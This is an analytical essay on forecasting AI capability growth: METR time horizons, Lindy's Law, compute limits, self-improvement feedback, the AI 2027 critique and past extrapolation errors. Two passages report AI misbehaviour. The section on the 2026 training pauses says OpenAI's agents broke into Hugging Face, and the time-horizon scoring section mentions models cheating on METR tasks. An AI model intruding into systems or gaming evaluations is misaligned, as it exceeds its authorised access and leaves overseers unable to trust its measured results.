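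METR's rule for handling the upper limit could also create a false appearance of slowdown. METR leaves models with estimated horizons above 16 hours out of its trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper on AI coding tools, does the same. Suppose two models have a true horizon of 14 hours, but measurement error gives one an estimate of 10 hours and the other 20. Only the 10-hour estimate stays in the data. The last part of the trend then contains too many underestimates, which lowers the measured growth rate. Including the estimates above 16 hours avoids this bias but relies on figures that METR calls unreliable.

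### METR's results of November 2026

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

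These results extend past July 2026, when the forecast from Ge and colleagues' model of base and reasoning ability begins to diverge from METR's exponential trend. So far they support continued growth. A rise from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September would mean the time horizon doubled every four months. But the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and a change of tasks in January altered the estimated growth rate by about 20%.

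The new tests also included work that computers can't check automatically, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Critics had long questioned whether METR's tasks represent real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* called the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this criticism by rating tasks for "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks, but their success rates rose as fast on those as on less messy ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both groups. However, no task scored above 8 on the 16-point messiness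 scale, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that progress on real work is much slower than METR's trend implies. Using figures from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that their models handle far shorter tasks inside the companies than the trend would suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend. If this continues, forecasts based on METR's tasks will be far too early for ordinary research work. But METR's trend implies only about one doubling in four months, and a shift in the kind of work OpenAI's staff gave the models could hide a change of that size.

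## What to assume when the data cannot decide

When bounded and unbounded curves fit the data equally well, forecasters have to decide how much weight to give each type. They look for evidence other than the fit, such as how long the trend has lasted, how fast its inputs can grow and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### The age of the trend

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that we should expect a trend nobody understands to last about as long again as it already has. He calls this Lindy's Law. His argument has four premises:

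1. We don't understand AI progress well enough to calculate when it will change, so we should treat it as a black box.
2. We are not looking at the trend at a special moment, so we are equally likely to be at any point in its life.
3. The lifetimes of such trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last extremely long.
4. The current trend began in 2019, seven years earlier.

Alexander illustrates the second premise with two geysers. If one last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because it would mean you had arrived at the very end of its cycle. If the other last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

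The numbers follow from the second premise. A trend of age a lasts at least s more years if its age is at most a/(a + s) of its total life. If every point in its life is equally likely, then

chance of lasting at least s more years = a / (a + s)

Under this formula, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more, and a 22% chance of ending sooner. Its chance of lasting at least seven more years is 7/14, so the median remaining duration is seven years. Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but the formula gives an infinite average because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly. For example, the trend has a 1% chance of lasting at least another 693 years.

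The 22% figure also assumes a particular Pareto distribution. More generally, the chance that a trend of age a lasts s more years is (a / (a + s))^k, where a higher k makes long-lived trends rarer. The next table applies this formula to a seven-year trend.

| k | Chance of ending within two years | Median further life | Average further life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 21 years | Infinite |
| 1 | 22% | 7 years | Infinite |
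| 2 | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| 3 | 53% | 1.8 years | 3.5 years |

Alexander's 22% comes from a Pareto distribution with k = 1. If the average remaining time really were seven years, k would be 2 and the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%. He admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

The start date matters just as much. These are the results for May 2026 with k = 1:

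| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| The "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The first reasoning models, September 2024 | 20 months | 54% |

Alexander's wording fits the last row best. He applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape" and says to count from its last change, and Epoch AI found strong evidence of such a change in 2024. A change of shape can also be an acceleration, so neither 22% nor 54% is the chance of a plateau.

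### The bet on old dogs

The rule is older than the debate about AI. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gave it a 50% chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

In a sequel with the same main title, Caves (2008) showed that the second premise can't support such forecasts. In a large group of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives. That is true of a dog picked at random, as long as you don't know its age. Once you know it, the forecast depends on how long dogs live:

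chance of lasting at least s more years = S(a + s) / S(a)

Here S(T) is the share of dogs, or trends, that last at least T years. The formula gives Gott's rule only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T, which is the Pareto distribution with k = 1. The rule therefore depends entirely on the third premise, not on the idea that we are at no special moment.

In 1999 Caves picked out the six dogs over ten years old from a list of his department's pets. Gott's rule gave each a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it wouldn't, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by June 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

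Caves accepts the rule when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. We can identify one for dogs, and we can for AI too, because we know roughly how fast developers add chips and staff and can work out when some of that growth must slow. The second premise is also doubtful for AI, because people start to argue about a trend once it has become large, not at a random point in its duration.

Alexander offers the rule as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI. He thinks anyone who predicts a plateau should either present a model or explain why they reject the default. That is a fair demand of someone who claims growth must stop now because all growth stops eventually. But the rule doesn't give a probability precise enough to plan with.

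### If computing power grows more slowly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast AI's inputs are growing. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3, and the staff of leading AI companies by 2 to 3. Growth this fast cannot last long. For example, a budget that starts at 1% of the world's economic output and triples every year would exceed all of that output in a little over four years.

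Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute:

growth of A per year = constant · A^(1−β) · E^λ

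E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a positive β means improvements get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. Everything that raises the time horizon then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving that rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Under OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028. In a projection based on those plans, AI would complete tasks that take people a month with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. A slowdown delays later milestones more, because more of the growth towards them happens after it begins.

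Their starting point, that horizons double every seven months, is out of date. The next table uses newer figures, with a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 that doubles every four months. In the last column, growth halves in January 2028.

| Tasks that take a person | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One month | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| One year | August 2028 | February 2029 |
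| Ten years | September 2029 | May 2031 |
| 125 years | November 2030 | October 2033 |

On these figures, month-long tasks would arrive before compute slowed at all.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms were nearly the same and only the compute differed. As the model requires, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest language models. They estimated most of these horizons from benchmark scores and don't regard the test as decisive.

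Recent evidence counts against strict proportionality. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution to research rather than to faster growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that contribution by assuming that only compute limits research, and they say their forecast does not hold if that assumption is wrong.

Forecasts based on inputs can also treat an acceleration as temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, suggests that horizons grew faster because developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning until it used about as much compute as the earlier stage of training. It nearly did by Grok 4, in July 2025. If the extra growth stopped there, it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. But METR's results of November 2026 still show a doubling time of under four months, so either this scale-up lasted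 longer or another source of growth replaced it.

### Which limits imply a ceiling

Most limits on inputs imply slower growth without a ceiling. Suppose efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, and then the inputs stop growing. In the formula above with β = 1, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year. After ten years it is 12 times as high, compared with 59,000 times if it had kept tripling. This growth looks like a plateau next to the old trend, although it has no upper limit.

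A ceiling requires an extra assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. They describe an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) · T

T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T stops growing, capability stalls at T² until someone builds a larger computer, however good the algorithms become.

Training also involves several processes, and some may be hard to improve. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on each of two necessary processes. If AI improves one of them until it needs almost no compute, the whole run still needs about half as much compute as before, and improving that process further saves very little.

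| Limit | Effect on AI capability | Ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, chips or money grow more slowly | Growth slows | No |
| Compute and research staff stop growing | Growth slows sharply as ideas get harder to find | No |
| Compute stops growing, and better algorithms need more of it | Growth stops | Yes, until compute grows again |
| One necessary process can't be improved | Gains from the others run out | Yes, until someone replaces the process |

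Training data could fit more than one row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data, and another that newer algorithms make better use of the data they have. They think filtering training text probably gives a one-time gain. Developers can more easily produce new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and AI may help.

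### Feedback and the knife edge

Input limits slow growth down, but AI that does AI research could speed it up. The simplest description is

dx/dt = x^(1+e)

where x is the level of capability and e is the strength of the feedback, after subtracting the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. This is Ord's growth rule with r = 1 + e, so growth is exponential when e is zero. If x starts at 1 and e is not zero, the solution is

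x = (1 − e·t)^(−1/e)

When e is positive, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/e, where x becomes infinite, so growth is hyperbolic. When e is negative, the bracket keeps growing and x follows a power law.

| e | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 610 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,100 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion | Infinite |

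At t = 1 the three values are within about 10% of each other, so early measurements can fail to show whether e is positive, negative or zero, just as they can fail to show a ceiling. Exponential growth requires e to be exactly zero, which Cunningham and colleagues call a knife edge. A forecaster who extends an exponential therefore makes a strong assumption about feedback too, unless steadily growing inputs drive the trend.

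### The AI Futures Project and titotal

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent. In the forecasting model behind it, time horizons may grow faster than exponentially even before AI speeds up research. One of the model's developers originally gave this a 45% chance.

The project had two main reasons. First, a system that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite time horizon. Second, longer tasks may require few new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has less to learn before managing a two-year one than a beginner has when moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

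In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal objected that past data gave little support to these curves. The critique also covered errors in how the project had presented its work. For example, *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* repeats titotal's finding that the curve shown to the public didn't match the one in the simulations. The project had updated its model on 8 June, and titotal thought this answered some, but not most, of the objections.

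If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at one second or one week. The forecast then depends mainly on the 10% figure, which a few years of data can hardly determine.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits a few mistakes, rejects most of the criticisms and announces a new model. It also defends publishing a flawed model, arguing that this lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to different views on how closely a curve has to match past data, and considers titotal too strict in places.

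titotal was right about the evidence. An infinite horizon at some unknown date doesn't show that the curve is already bending. But past data don't establish a constant doubling time either, and the doubling times METR has measured since then have been shorter than the long-run average. A break between two exponentials would also explain that.

The new model still has this problem. According to Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, its date for the first automated programmer can move from 2028 to 2050 if one parameter changes. That parameter sets how much harder or easier successive doublings become, and there is little data on it. The next table shows a simplified version, again starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and a first doubling of four months.

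| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Horizon of 125 years reached |
|---|---|
| 10% less | February 2029 |
| 5% less | November 2029 |
| The same | November 2030 |
| 5% more | May 2032 |
| 10% more | June 2034 |

In February 2026 METR published a simpler model by Kwa, based on the project's model but with only eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Using fewer parameters makes a forecast easier to check but doesn't make up for the missing data.

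### Is feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly, without fitting a curve to capability over time. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research improves the algorithms. Progress can keep accelerating with no growth in other inputs if

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

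Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is assumed to be 1. Capability, measured on the ECI, rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Each additional ECI point raises engineers' productivity by an estimated 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, and dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 9% per point. At that rate, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 ECI points and makes research effort 1.9 times as large, but research effort would have to triple to keep the acceleration going.

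Small changes in the inputs can reverse this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues mention a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they measured. But they also think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the return at only 2% to 4% per point.

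The average since early 2025 may also understate the current return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is probably still too weak to produce a self-sustaining acceleration but is getting stronger, and they do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic doesn't show that the threshold has been passed. At 9% per point, the product above is about 0.56. If other inputs kept growing, feedback of that strength would eventually make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without it (1/(1 − 0.56)). Growth would then settle at the faster rate, but would slow if the other inputs stopped growing.

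*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. The paper points out that this compounding can begin before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without it. A forecaster therefore needs measurements of the research process, such as how much researchers gain from each new model.

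Feedback could also be limited to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, but remain slow in other work. The ECI and the time horizon would then rise much faster than AI's usefulness in the wider economy.

### New methods for exhausted ones

Each method of building AI may have a ceiling even if the overall trend does not, because researchers switch to a new method when the old one stops improving. In Alexander's account of the air speed record, jet engines replaced propellers, and each type improved until it approached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because, as he understands it, no one had enough economic or political reason to pay for the next type of engine.

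In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he applies the idea to people who think that language models can never match human intelligence and that the danger is therefore remote. He lists the main discoveries behind today's models:

| Date | Discovery |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer |
| 2022 | Training on human feedback, which led to chatbots |
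| 2024 | Reasoning at length before answering |

The last three gaps are seven, five and two years. Alexander argues that even if language models need replacing, the replacement may not take long.

The argument is a sound reply to the claim that a new method must be decades away, but it is weak evidence that one will arrive on time. His list includes a gap of 43 years and leaves out the methods that failed, and its recent steps may seem important only because they are recent. The theorem of Ge and colleagues on products of logistic curves has the opposite weakness, because it produces a plateau by assuming that no further method will arrive.

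Suppose each method provides three years of growth, and the next arrives at random after three years on average. The chance that it comes too late is 37%, so only one in ten runs of five replacements would avoid a flat stretch. If researchers work on several alternatives and one arrives every year on average, the chance of a delay falls to 5%, and 77% of such runs would avoid a flat stretch. Smooth growth therefore depends on how many alternatives researchers are developing, which forecasters could try to count.

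### The training pauses of 2026

AI companies can also interrupt a trend on purpose. In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

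Forecasters' data until then contained no pauses of this kind, so no curve fitted to that data could show how often pauses would happen or how long they would last. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8% below the trend, and a one-year pause at an eighth of the trend. Some of the loss might be temporary, because developers can keep buying chips and studying algorithms during a pause.

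Public opposition can slow growth in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Pauses and protests may become more common as AI becomes more capable, and they would then slow progress like the crowding term in a logistic curve. But their strength would depend on politics and companies' decisions, and a forecaster could not have estimated it from data from the years when AI was too weak to provoke them.

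## Past extrapolation errors and calibrated ranges

When the data can't show which curve is right, forecasters can look at how far earlier extrapolations missed. Some forecasters predicted ceilings that the quantity soon passed, and others extended growth that later stopped. Famous failures show how a good fit can mislead, but to decide how wide a range should be, forecasters need a large set of past forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes.

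### A ceiling for the United States

Pearl and Reed (1920), in *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, fitted a logistic curve to the 13 censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million people. The curve fit well, and they also had a reason for its shape, since they assumed that growth depends on the current population and on the land's unused capacity to support more people (passage reprinted in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*).

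Twenty years later, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, checked the forecast. The 1940 census had come in 3.7% below the curve, so they fitted a new one to all 16 censuses, with a lower ceiling of 184 million. The next table compares both curves with the counts in the State of Wyoming's *U.S. Decennial Census Population*, in millions. (These counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which the curves leave out, but the two states add less than 1%.)

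| Year | Census | 1920 curve | 1940 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 123.2 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 132.2 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.3 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |
| 2020 | 331.4 | 190.3 | 178.8 |

The original forecast stayed within 4% of the census for four decades. It was 11% too low in 1960, and by 1970 the population had passed the supposed ceiling. The 1940 curve fitted the 16 censuses better, with a typical error of 0.9 million people instead of 1.4 million, but made a worse forecast of every later census.

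The population in the last census used for the 1920 fit was 47% of the fitted ceiling. Logistic fits tend to put the latest reading at about that level, whatever the true ceiling is. The statistician Udny Yule, whose 1925 address Shulman also reprints, pointed out that a logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls continuously. The American growth rate instead rose from 7% in the 1930s to 15% in the 1940s and 18% in the 1950s, so the fit could have been doubted before the population passed the ceiling.

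*Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the extra growth to the United States being an open system, unlike the world as a whole. But Pearl and Reed had already counted immigration among the forces that would weaken as the country filled up. They also made their forecast conditional on no "serious or cataclysmic" change in the conditions of growth. This condition is sensible, but it makes a forecast hard to score because almost any miss can count as a change in conditions.

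Pearl drew a similar curve for the world's population, which was then about 2.1 billion. According to Time's *Flattened Population*, he expected it to level off at 2.6 billion some 160 years later. The population passed 2.6 billion in the early 1950s.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast in the other direction also concerned world population. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958 and fitted hyperbolic growth to them. They reasoned that people cooperate, so a larger population can support faster growth. The fitted curve was

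N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It becomes infinite in November 2026, and von Foerster and colleagues put the uncertainty at 5.5 years either way.

They had also tested how stable this date was. They calculated that the data available to Charlemagne would have given a date within 300 years of it, and the data available to Napoleon a date within 30. This resembles rolling-origin validation, but it only showed that the curve had described the past consistently. They added that they were extrapolating just 4% beyond the last data point. That is true in calendar years, but their curve required the population to grow from about 3 billion to infinity in that time.

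For decades, the world's population kept up with the forecast. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in Science called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms reports that the population was still ahead in 1994. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, it fell behind around 2000. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for that year, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were just under 8 billion. The forecast date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive.

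The failure was visible in the growth rate much earlier. *Global population* finds that the relationship between population and its growth rate changed around 1970. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, but the actual rate was below 2%. Population stayed close to the curve for longer because it had started slightly above it and because small differences in growth take time to add up. Forecasters of time horizons can likewise detect a slowdown sooner from the doubling time than from the horizon itself, if they can measure the doubling time precisely enough.

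The prediction of an infinite population came from the choice of formula rather than from the data. *Footprints to singularity* fits a curve that grows faster than any exponential but stays finite, and it is within 10% of every population estimate from 1700 to 1987. Extended to 2026, the curve gives about 13 billion people, which is far too many but not absurd. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a hyperbola that becomes infinite around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

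### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

Astral Codex Ten describes two series of official projections that repeatedly predicted a levelling-off. Each year, the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that annual solar installations would stay near the latest record or fall, but they kept growing. United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the decline slowing, but in most of those countries it continued at the same pace. South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off in 2025, though, so such a forecast can be wrong for years and then come true.

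The energy agency presents its projections as scenarios that follow from stated policies, not as forecasts, but readers used them as forecasts because the agency offered no separate ones. The repeated misses are stronger evidence than a single miss would be, because a forecaster who widened the range or raised its centre after each miss would soon have done better.

Airspeed is an example of growth that stopped. The official record rose from 755 km/h in 1939 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965, doubling roughly every 12 years. Extending this exponential in 1965 would have given a forecast of more than 100,000 km/h for 2026. The actual record, set in 1976, is about 3,500 km/h. But crewed spacecraft had gone more than ten times as fast by 1969, so whether the trend stopped depends on which vehicles are counted.

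People remember these cases because the forecasts failed. Alexander's list contains only plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, and a critic of AI forecasts could compile an equally long list of exponentials that stopped. Neither list would show how often such forecasts fail, because both omit the successful forecasts. Estimating a failure rate requires forecasting a whole set of technologies by a fixed rule and counting every error.

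### Forecasts from past dates for many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted the formulas to the data before a given year, forecast the later costs, and repeated this for every possible starting year.

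Nagy and colleagues compared six laws for how costs fall. In the general form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially over time. In Wright's law, they fall as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Goddard's law uses annual production instead, and the other three combine or delay these. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The law that combined Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data, so Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

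Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A forecaster who focuses only on choosing a law may therefore be addressing the smaller source of error.

Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years and costs halve every six, each doubling of production cuts costs by 29%, and both laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. Similarly, when AI forecasters plot progress against both date and training compute, agreement between the two forecasts adds little confidence as long as compute grows steadily.

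None of the six laws includes a cost floor. The study can show how large the errors from extrapolating steady trends are, but not whether a forecaster could have spotted the technologies that were about to stop improving.

### Why ranges widen with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned past errors into ranges for new forecasts. They described costs as a random walk with drift:

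y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year) and n is a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks accumulate in a random walk because each year starts from where the last one ended, whereas on an ordinary trend line an unusually bad year has no effect on later years. The forecast for τ years ahead adds μτ to the latest value of y.

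The forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add τ times K² to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from only m past changes, and a small mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. Together these give

expected squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

The first factor accounts for the fact that K must be estimated too. The next table gives the square root of this expression, which is the typical error in multiples of one year's typical shock.

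| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

With only five past changes, a ten-year forecast has about twice the typical error of one based on 33.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on five past changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, probably because shocks persist and one bad year tends to lead to another. They added a parameter θ, the share of each shock that carries over into the next year, and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well. A direct estimate from the individual records gave only 0.25, so the ranges fit past errors partly because the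 researchers tuned them to fit.

Solar panels make a good worked example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a typical shock of 0.15. With persistent shocks, the variance of the forecast is K²·A/(1 + θ²), where

A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)

For 2030, τ is 17 and A is 66.2. The variance is 0.0225 × 66.2 / 1.397, or 1.07, and its square root is 1.03. The median forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt. The 95% range extends a factor of e^(1.96 × 1.03), about 7.6, in each direction.

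| Year | Median price per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

Although solar panel prices had fallen for more than three decades, the method still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Nagy and colleagues used a different method and found similarly wide ranges. With data up to 2009, they estimated that the expected error in the cost of solar electricity would be a factor of two for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030. Many forecasts of AI progress give much narrower ranges, based on much shorter records.

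These ranges may still be too narrow for a forecaster who doesn't know which trends will last. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at an earlier date could not have known which ones to leave out. Farmer and Lafond did keep the breaks in the remaining records, so the errors reflect those breaks.

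Forecasts in this data set improved as the records grew longer, up to the 16 changes that could be tested well. That favours fitting time horizons to all the data since 2019 unless there is separate evidence of a break, and Epoch AI has found such evidence. Technologies that improved faster were more erratic. DNA sequencing, the fastest, had a drift of −0.84 and a typical shock of 0.83. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a drift of about 1.2, faster than any of the 53 technologies. Task lengths and costs are different quantities, so the comparison is loose, but there is no evidence in the data set that growth this fast can be predicted to within a few per cent.

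### A forecast of time horizons for the end of 2026

Few forecasts of AI progress come with a date, a measurable outcome and stated probabilities. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes one that does. On 14 January 2026 its author, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year:

| Percentile | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 20th | About 15 hours |
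| 50th (median) | 24 hours |
| 80th | About 40 hours |

The best measured model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. The author raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster.

METR's doubling times from different start dates show how much that judgement mattered. On the suite then in use, extrapolating the trend since 2019 gives 20 hours at the end of 2026, the trend since 2023 gives 26 hours, and the trend since 2024 gives 62. The forecast therefore gave the fastest of the three well under a 20% chance.

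Within weeks, an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 made the forecast look too low. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The author now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. The January percentiles implied only about a 1% chance of that outcome, assuming they came from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Such a large change in the author's central guess within a few weeks suggests that the January forecast gave too little probability to very long horizons.

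METR's results of November 2026 fall between the two forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours, or one work week, is right at the January forecast's 80th percentile. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from September, it would reach about 85 hours at the end of December, well above the January range but still short of 100 hours. The revised guess didn't include percentiles, so nobody can check whether its range was reasonable.

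The score also depends on what counts as the outcome. METR has changed its tasks since January, and the forecast did not specify which set to use. Depending on how METR treats cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol could fall either below the January forecast's 20th percentile or far above its 80th. A forecaster who wants a clear result has to name the test, the scoring rule and the date in advance.

### Building one forecast from several shapes

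The January forecast had a single centre, close to one trend. A forecaster who thinks several curve shapes are possible can forecast with each separately and then combine the results.

Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and a forecaster wants to predict it for the end of 2027. The forecaster considers three shapes for the growth curve. On a plateau, the horizon doubles only once more. On a steady trend, it doubles every four months, or four times. After an upward break, it doubles seven times.

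Planned Obsolescence gives one reason to take such a break seriously. Few tasks require a year of indivisible work, since people usually divide large software projects into pieces that take a few weeks. AI systems that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, in which case the horizon would rise very quickly. The author doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

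Each shape also needs a range. In this example, each forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling for the plateau, one doubling for the steady trend and one and a half doublings for the break. All the weights and widths are illustrative.

| Shape | Weight | Median (hours) | 80% range (hours) | Chance of less than a working month | Chance of more than a working year |
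|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 25% | 80 | 51 to 125 | 98% | 0% |
| Steady trend | 50% | 640 | 260 to 1,560 | 3% | 5% |
| Upward break | 25% | 5,120 | 1,350 to 19,400 | 0% | 82% |
| Combined | | 630 | 73 to 6,700 | 26% | 23% |

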